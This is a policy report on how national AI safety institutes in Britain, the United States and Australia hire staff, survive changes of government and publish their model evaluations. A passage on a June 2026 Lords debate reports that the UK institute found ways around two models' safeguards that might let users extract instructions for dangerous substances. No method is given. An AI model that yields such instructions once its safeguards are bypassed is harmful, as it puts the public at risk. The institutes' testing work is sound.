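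The New York Times reports that former industry staff at the British institute have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude. The institute's published findings don't suggest that these staff are lenient, but it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot compare what it publishes about different companies with what it withholds.

Working for an AI developer while holding a public post is a more serious problem than having worked for one beforehand. Matt Clifford, a former vice-chair of the British taskforce's advisory board, took a job managing international affairs at Anthropic in 2026 and at first planned to remain chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford then announced his resignation from ARIA but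 agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*.

Having worked for an AI developer should not by itself disqualify a candidate, even for the top job. Instead, an institute's leaders should hold no shares in a developer, have no other job at one, and leave decisions about a recent employer to a deputy for a fixed period. A government may still find a candidate's history unacceptable, but it should decide that before the person starts. The Commerce Department chose Burns, and the White House appears to have objected only after he started, which may discourage other researchers from leaving a developer to join an institute.

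### Government pay and industry pay

The highest ordinary salaries at the British and American institutes are almost the same. The table uses the exchange rates given earlier for budgets.

| Post | Salary | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK, most technical offers | £65,000 to £145,000 | 88,000 to 196,000 |
| US, AI research scientist | $120,579 to $195,200 | 121,000 to 195,000 |
| Australia, head of research and testing | A$180,000 to A$200,000 | 126,000 to 140,000 |

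Australia offered the person leading all its technical work less than a senior researcher without management duties could earn in London or Washington. The top of the British range is about 40% higher. That range comes from a job advertisement by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose senior leaders can earn more. The American range comes from NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, an advertisement from December 2025.

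Many of the British institute's staff turned down industry pay packages worth several million dollars, according to The New York Times. Even US$2 million is about ten times the institute's usual maximum pay.

Britain's institute offers specialists up to £145,000 by adding an allowance to a civil service salary. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of one of the institute's advertisements, lists a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230 at the top level. The allowance lets the institute pay specialists more without raising the salaries of other officials on the same base. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, about £19,900 a year at the top level, but contributes nothing on the allowance.

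In Germany, the industry association Bitkom wants the new institute to pay salaries outside the standard public scale. The Decoder reported Bitkom's argument that the institute needs people with international reputations who can test models on an equal footing with Anthropic or OpenAI. Bitkom also asked for secure infrastructure and political backing at the highest level. Its argument about pay is sound, because German agencies would be competing for staff with the same companies as Britain. But the German institute currently consists of two existing agencies, so the government can put off the decision until the institute hires its own staff. The British allowance would be easier to copy than a separate pay scale.

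Institutes could not close the pay gap with industry by raising salaries, and none has tried. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the taskforce admitted in its second progress report, in October 2023, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". Modest salaries therefore tend to attract people who already care deeply about AI risk, or who are early in their careers and value experience more than money. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks models' safeguards, was 25 when The New York Times interviewed him. However, critics can accuse a team recruited for its worries about AI of finding what it expected to find.

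### How institutes find technical staff

#### Open calls

Almost as soon as he was appointed, Hogarth asked on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch, mentioning that he had £100 million to spend and a global conference to prepare for. A post on an effective altruism forum, *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, repeated the invitation and linked to an online form. These posts cost nothing and reached people who would not have looked at a civil service jobs site, though they mostly reached those who already followed the subject.

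The US institute published a similar form in December 2025, described in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The form was not a job application, and candidates for the research scientist post had to apply separately through USAJobs, the federal recruitment site. An open call gives an institute a list of names, but it saves time only if officials can then make offers quickly.

#### Senior researchers first

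The taskforce recruited well-known people, who help to attract others, before it advertised ordinary posts. In October 2023, Computer Weekly reported Leung's arrival from OpenAI and two new vacancies, for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer. Hogarth had been in the job for four months by then.

Irving's account of his own decision shows how such a candidate might think. He asked many people whether he should join the institute, and all but one thought it was the better choice. When he asked what he would do there, since others already ran the evaluations, someone asked him what he thought, and he wrote a long list on a whiteboard. The institute thus let a senior researcher define much of his own job. This freedom is an attraction that costs a government little, but it works less well once the agenda is full.

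#### Joint university posts and leave

Academics can join an institute without giving up a permanent job. Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford, and the political scientist Rob Reich took public service leave from Stanford to advise the American institute. Universities are a good source of leaders because their researchers are less likely than company staff to own shares in an AI developer. But academics may work at the institute for only part of the week, or leave when their time away from the university ends.

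The American institute also takes part in a National Academies research associateship programme, which accepts applications in February and August, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. It has also offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. These arrangements bring in skills that the institute could not hire permanently on its small budget.

#### Secondments and tours of duty

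People on secondment keep a job elsewhere and usually return to it. The British taskforce took on two non-profit founders this way in 2023. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* notes that the British and American governments promised in September 2025 to exchange staff between their institutes. Staff seconded from a developer would bring the most current knowledge, but their salaries and futures would still depend on a company that the institute tests. They could safely build software or help design general methods, but they should not test their employer's models or a competitor's.

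Some employees of the British institute call working there a government "tour of duty". The phrase seems to describe how people think of the job more than a type of contract. Seeing the job this way makes the pay cut easier to accept, since a researcher gives up two years of industry pay rather than a whole career's. Irving stayed for about two years. An institute that recruits this way can expect frequent departures, so it must keep recruiting and document its methods well enough for others to repeat them.

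#### Exceptions to civil service rules

Governments can exempt technical posts from some of the ordinary rules. In Britain, some research posts sit outside the government's pay framework for digital specialists, and the institute's technical roles, unlike its other roles, are open to almost all nationalities. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order told the federal personnel office to consider direct-hire authority for AI specialists. This authority speeds up selection by letting agencies skip parts of the usual competition, but it does not change pay or security checks.

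UK AISI's selection process resembles a technology company's. Candidates for technical roles send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, according to UK AISI's *Careers*. NIST's process stayed closer to standard federal hiring. It advertised the research scientist post under the title "IT Specialist (AI)" and warned that reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé. The vacancy opened on 4 December 2025, but NIST did not publish its own notice until 19 December, ten days before the deadline.

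#### An office in San Francisco

Many AI researchers live near San Francisco and would have to move their families to work in a capital city. The American institute has an office there as well as in Washington, and the British institute chose San Francisco for its first overseas office. Being near the developers makes it easier for staff to meet them, but it also makes it just as easy for those companies to hire staff back.

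An institute can lose senior people because of its location, as happened when Irving moved back to the Bay Area. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that a nearby office might not have kept him full-time, since he also wanted to start a non-profit, but that he planned to keep advising the institute.

### Citizenship and security clearance

Nationality rules vary between institutes. The American institute employs only US citizens, and Australia's first job advertisements were open only to Australian citizens. But Britain can sponsor visas for technical staff. Davies, for example, is an American who leads a team in London.

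Security clearance further narrows the pool of candidates. Britain's two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. Not every post at the institute needs clearance, so recent arrivals can still work on testing software or on public research. But UK AISI's *Research Scientist* advertisement for a chemical and biological role required Developed Vetting and restricted which nationalities could apply. Few people know both frontier AI and dangerous biology, and most of those who do have not lived in Britain for ten years.

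The rules therefore shrink the pool most for the tests that are hardest to staff. They also affect existing staff. Wallich, quoted in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, says that slow and restrictive clearance can stop experts without long UK residence from sharing what they know in classified meetings. An institute can partly avoid this problem by having uncleared researchers design a general method and cleared colleagues apply it to secret material. Hiring promising people early and starting their vetting at once would also help, although residence requirements still take years to satisfy.

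### The Australian advertisements

In Australia's first recruitment round, in December 2025 and January 2026, the department sought a general manager, a head of research and testing, research scientists, engineers and risk specialists. Their work was to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, hacking, loss of control and attempts to influence people.

For the head of research and testing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described an ideal candidate who had:

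- led empirical research on frontier AI systems
- designed safety evaluations for frontier models
- published rigorous research
- run ambitious teams from several disciplines
- built partnerships with government, industry, universities or civil society
- led international collaborations or work on standards

It expected these skills in people with five years of empirical research experience. The successful candidate would design the tests, run the team day to day, represent Australia abroad and advise senior officials.

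Each requirement is reasonable on its own, but perhaps only a few dozen people in the world meet all of them, and most are not Australian. Some qualified Australians probably work for developers in San Francisco or London, and they would have had to move home and accept A$200,000 at most. The pool was larger if the list wasn't taken literally, and the department was sensibly flexible on some points. It accepted experience from related fields such as statistics, psychology and cybersecurity, and it let staff work anywhere in Australia. For more junior research posts, it asked for three years of experience.

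Hiring took longer than the department had planned. Officials had hoped new staff would arrive in December, but most applications closed on 18 January 2026. They then had just over 14 weeks to select people, complete checks and wait for them to leave their old jobs before the April target for in-house testing. When Conroy started, ABC News described her as the institute's first confirmed member.

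The civil service procedure may have helped with later hiring, because officials could keep suitable but unsuccessful candidates on a list for up to 18 months and offer them a post without a new application. This suits an institute that grows in stages, provided the best candidates haven't taken other jobs.

A government that wants to move faster could advertise the technical posts before it announces the institute, or at least on the same day. It could also split the Australian research post in two, with one person for the science and another for diplomacy and advice to ministers. Few researchers do all three well, and those who do can earn far more elsewhere.

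### Turnover and staff numbers in 2026

Britain has kept its institute's leadership posts filled through several changes of director. Ilott moved up in August 2025 to become the science department's interim director general for AI, with the institute among his responsibilities. Beaumont replaced him as director and returned to GCHQ after about a year. De Zoete took over in August 2026. All three changes kept experienced people within government, but three directors in three years is a lot for an institute whose work depends on developers' trust. Hogarth has chaired the institute throughout, which has probably made the changes easier.

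The institute has also lost senior scientists. Its careers page now lists both Irving and Gal as former leaders. Leung, the chief technology officer, stayed, but after she became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 she divided her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Her promotion also gave the institute more influence.

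Britain does not publish how many of the more than 100 technical staff at its institute leave each year. Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate people in the British public sector, which could matter more than pay to researchers who knowingly accepted a low salary. Irving thought friction with the rest of government had eased during his two years. In his experience, officials who used their freedom to get results usually gained more of it.

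The US institute is in a worse position, though its numbers are also incomplete. In February 2025, NIST's probationary employees, who typically include recent recruits, expected to lose their jobs, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted". Rules that make new employees the easiest to dismiss are particularly dangerous for a new organisation, because almost everyone there is a recent recruit.

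NIST as a whole has lost more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office, CyberScoop reported. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which does related work on testing and standards, lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left. That is almost a quarter of its staff, if the 289 excludes those who left. The American network ABC News also reported departures from the institute itself in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but did not give a number. The institute has had no permanent director since Fall resigned.

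Neither institute was recruiting much when it last updated its careers page. None of the American institute's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, and the British institute said it had no open technical roles. A pause can mean that a team is full or that it cannot afford anyone else. The British institute can probably start hiring again with the extra money the Treasury promised in October. The American institute would have to replace the people it has lost without a larger budget.

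## Whether an institute survives a change of government

A new government can keep an institute but change its mission or stop it from publishing. The way an institute is founded can therefore protect its existence, its mission or its freedom to publish without protecting the other two. The British and American institutes have both outlived the governments that founded them, but both missions have changed, and the American institute has stopped publishing its evaluations of models.

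| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of leader since the founding | Sunak to Starmer (July 2024), Starmer to Burnham (July 2026) | Biden to Trump (January 2025) |
| Names | AI Safety Institute (2023), AI Security Institute (February 2025) | US AI Safety Institute (2023), Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by November 2026) |
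| Mission | More work on security and crime, less on bias | More work on foreign competition and help for industry |
| Published evaluations of models | Some | Reportedly paused since June 2026 |
| Statute | Promised in 2024, not passed | Proposed in the House |

### Britain: a new name and a delayed law

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 inherited the institute from the Conservatives and promised to strengthen it. That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that ministers planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which means that an act of Parliament would establish it and define its powers. They expected an act to show developers how to work with the institute over the long term and to give it more power and independence.

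The first change was the institute's new name, which Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

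Kyle was only partly right when he said the institute's work would not change. The same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the founding paper had listed biased outputs among the harms to test for. Most of the other original subjects remained. In October 2025 a minister still listed hacking, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous systems as part of the institute's work.

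AI Now, a research institute that often criticises the AI industry, saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. It warned that the models create security risks because they are vulnerable to cyber-attack. This is a reason for the safety institute to test models before the armed forces use them, but if it works closely with the defence ministry, it may find it awkward to report that a model the ministry wants is unsafe.

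Ministers have made little visible progress on the promised act. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark answered a written question about whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. She wrote that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute. Baroness Lloyd made the same point about regulators in October, when a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute.

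Calls for the institute to have stronger powers grew in 2026. In a June debate in the House of Lords, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before their launch, including weaknesses that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The member said Anthropic had gone ahead with a release anyway, and that the institute should have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed only that the institute had tested both models before launch.

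The power to stop a launch would make the institute a regulator, which goes well beyond establishing it in law. An act could protect the institute's existence and still leave developers free to ignore it.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and by September the government still had not introduced an AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for one. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, but it would ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes this as a system able to damage national security by overriding or sidestepping the authorities. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one lacks the government's support.

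Burnham prefers to agree on international principles before passing a British AI bill. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The institute would publish proposed international standards, offer its expertise to other countries and help companies with independent evaluations. All of this relies on voluntary cooperation.

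The G20 leaders meet in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If ministers wait for them to sign the compact before legislating, the institute will be four years old and still won't have an act.

### The United States: from "safety" to "super intelligence"

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had set the US institute's first tasks. In *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, Baksh (2025) reported concerns about the institute's fate. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said he would try again to write the institute into law after an attempt in 2024 failed.

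The administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell reported that Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute never had the power to limit anyone, so his criticism fits Biden's wider policy better than the institute's voluntary guidance. In a presentation that month, NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay inside the agency and become industry's main government contact for testing.

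The institute's daily work changed less than the language used to describe it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recalls that observers had expected a turn from safety to faster AI development, but the institute kept testing models. It also signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026. Its published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, continued this testing work while also suiting the new interest in foreign competition.

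The larger change came with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, according to Mondaq, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit. The government uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualify.

The order made the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency responsible for developing those tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The NSA's director also decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The institute already had staff and agreements for testing before release, but the letter does not name it among the agencies in charge. Trump therefore expanded government testing but gave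 a central part of it to agencies other than the institute.

The institute's director, Chris Fall, then resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as NIST's director only on 30 June, became acting head while continuing to run NIST. The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but it had not done so by 8 November.

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and by the end of the month NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that title. By November the institute had adopted the term too, becoming CAISSI. Its stated role as industry's main contact for testing was the same as in 2025, so this latest renaming seems to have mattered much less than the June order.

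### The halt to published evaluations

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that his officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's story as a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. The pause was apparently still in place five months later, when the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

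The institute still publishes some material, and NIST is still taking comments on the institute's draft guidance for measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. The halt therefore seems limited to findings about particular models, which customers, foreign governments and critics of the companies most want to see.

Some findings can reasonably be kept secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer systems could help an attacker. The British institute withholds results for similar reasons. But a general pause also covers findings that would help the public and reveal little to attackers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made this argument in his June letter to two White House officials. He wrote that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models, and that open findings help other researchers. He asked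 the administration to let the NSA and the institute work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

Budd's letter also shows that concern about the halt extends beyond Trump's opponents. By August, more members of Congress were asking about the halt, and OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

### The House bill to put the institute into law

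Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, one of them a Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, which would be the institute's fourth name. The text from two days earlier has these main provisions:

- **Director:** the commerce secretary appoints one within three months.
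- **Testing:** the centre evaluates American and foreign frontier models, with voluntary agreements for access.
- **Publication:** the director "may" publish evaluations.
- **Confidentiality:** a developer's information is exempt from freedom of information requests, and no government may use it to regulate that developer.
- **Staff:** the secretary can hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules.
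- **Powers:** the centre cannot regulate or enforce anything.
- **Duration:** the law expires after five years.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the institute's current budget. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in separate annual laws.

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He argued that the bill gives the centre too many responsibilities for the smaller sum, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre would have to define which systems count as frontier models, run classified and unclassified tests, help write standards and compare American capabilities with those of rival countries. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at a July hearing that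 the institute needed more resources, particularly to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry.

Nobody has published a cost estimate that arrives at $100 million. Obernolte admitted that nobody could yet know the right figure and withdrew his amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but worried that settling the number too early could endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 specially paid experts. An institute that has been losing staff would struggle to spend ten times its budget well if it could offer competitive pay to only 15 people.

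The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Members added work on standards for AI agents, explaining how models reach their answers, and AI systems that do AI research. The full House does not seem to have voted on the bill since. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

A wider bill might write the institute into law instead. A draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June would also have put CAISI into statute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It was far more contentious than H.R. 9363 because it would have blocked many state AI laws. The draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

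In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's wider bill before losing their majority. The institute's share would be $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. That is $300 million over three years, compared with $120 million over six in H.R. 9363. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to keep stricter state laws in force and might go ahead without Obernolte.

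Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, while Trump remains president. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the timing uncertain. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models, which could build on the institute. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, which could replace the institute.

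### Does a body without a statute lack legitimacy?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes the most systematic case against founding an institute by ministerial decision. It rates six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria from political theory. Two of the criteria are legitimacy, which means that the people affected could reasonably accept the reasons given for decisions, and resilience, which means that the arrangement can withstand shocks.

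Rost rates the British institute as strained on both. Parliament never legislated for it, and by his count its mandate changed twice in 15 months, the second time to exclude bias and discrimination. He argues that politicians rather than technical experts made these changes, and that nothing would replace the institute if it lost their support. Its testing software, Inspect, would survive because anyone can download it, but it could not replace the institute in negotiating with developers or warning ministers.

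His argument about resilience is stronger than his argument about legitimacy. Elected ministers set the priorities for most government research and answer to Parliament for them. People who cared about bias lost something in 2025, but a government with a majority could have written the same narrow mission into an act.

Rost's other ratings also suggest that legislation is not enough. He rates the EU's AI Act as strained on legitimacy, although he calls it the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world. He rates the US medical device regulator, which is backed by decades of legislation, as strained on resilience, partly because it has lost about 15% of its workforce. He made all the ratings alone and acknowledges that another analyst could reach different ones, so they are more useful as a list of weaknesses to check than as measurements.

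The British record is the best reply to him. Without an act, the institute has more than quadrupled its technical staff since early 2024, kept its funding under three prime ministers and been promised more. Burnham moved it closer to his office and asked it to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks. An act alone would not have produced any of this.

But Britain has not yet had a government that wanted the institute gone, which is when resilience would matter most. The institute has grown under ministers who liked it, and even friendly ministers can lose interest. AI seemed a "largely peripheral" matter to Burnham when he took office, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A commentator for UnHerd, also quoted there, thought he came to take the subject seriously only because of a cyber-attack on the welfare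 department and the institute's letter.

### Would a statute have prevented the American changes?

Obernolte's main argument for a statute is continuity. At a January 2026 hearing, he said it would be unhealthy for each new administration to start a new agency, and Kratsios supported putting the institute into law, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But the institute had already survived the change of president, and H.R. 9363 would have done little about most of what happened to it afterwards.

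| Event | Would H.R. 9363 have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Renaming | Formally, yes |
| Change of mission in 2025 | Partly, but the bill adopts much of the new mission |
| Classified testing assigned to other agencies | Probably not |
| Halt to published evaluations | No, because publication is optional |
| Removal of Collin Burns as director | No, because the bill gives no protection from dismissal |
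| Long vacancy | Probably not, because the deadline covers only the first appointment |
| Informal reporting to the White House | No |

Even a name set by law gives limited protection. Congress named the Department of Defense by statute, but Trump's officials now call it the Department of War.

The bill would still make the institute harder to abolish, since a president could not repeal the law alone. If Congress passed the bill this winter, that protection would last until the winter of 2031–32, including the next change of president in January 2029. The commerce secretary would also have to report the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps to Congress each year, which would make gradual neglect easier to notice.

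A law could protect publication by requiring a public summary of every evaluation within, say, six months. If the director certified that publication would be dangerous, the full report would go to a committee of Congress instead. The law could also set a deadline for filling any vacancy and require the secretary to explain a dismissal to Congress. Such rules would leave the president in charge of policy but make it harder to silence the institute without anyone noticing.

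Developers might object to compulsory publication and hand over fewer models, since access is voluntary. Legislators could reduce that risk by limiting the duty to publish to models already on sale. The institute can test those without the developer's cooperation, and customers have the most immediate use for the results.

### The link to the White House

In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. It did not name the office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the institute. It pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation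 of Super Intelligence Force*. The force's role overlaps with the institute's role as industry's main contact in government.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings, including those on biological weapons and hacking, to please the technology industry. In June the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. The testers now reportedly answer to the staff of President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so a report of serious danger would contradict him.

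Others think the link could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A unit with $10 million a year and an acting head has little influence inside the Commerce Department, and even less over the NSA. Kratsios's support for a larger budget fits this view. H.R. 9363 would give the institute's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, so even the institute's supporters in Congress want it to have influence with the president.

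The British institute is also close to its head of government, and so far this seems to have helped it. Burnham moved it through a public announcement and asked it to publish its warning, whereas the American arrangement is informal, so outsiders cannot find out who may see a draft report or change it.

The evidence so far favours the critics, since the institute has not gained a permanent director, a larger budget or permission to resume its reports. However, the halt to publication began months before the reported change and cannot be a result of it. A published evaluation of a leading American model, especially an unflattering one, would support those who expect the link to help.
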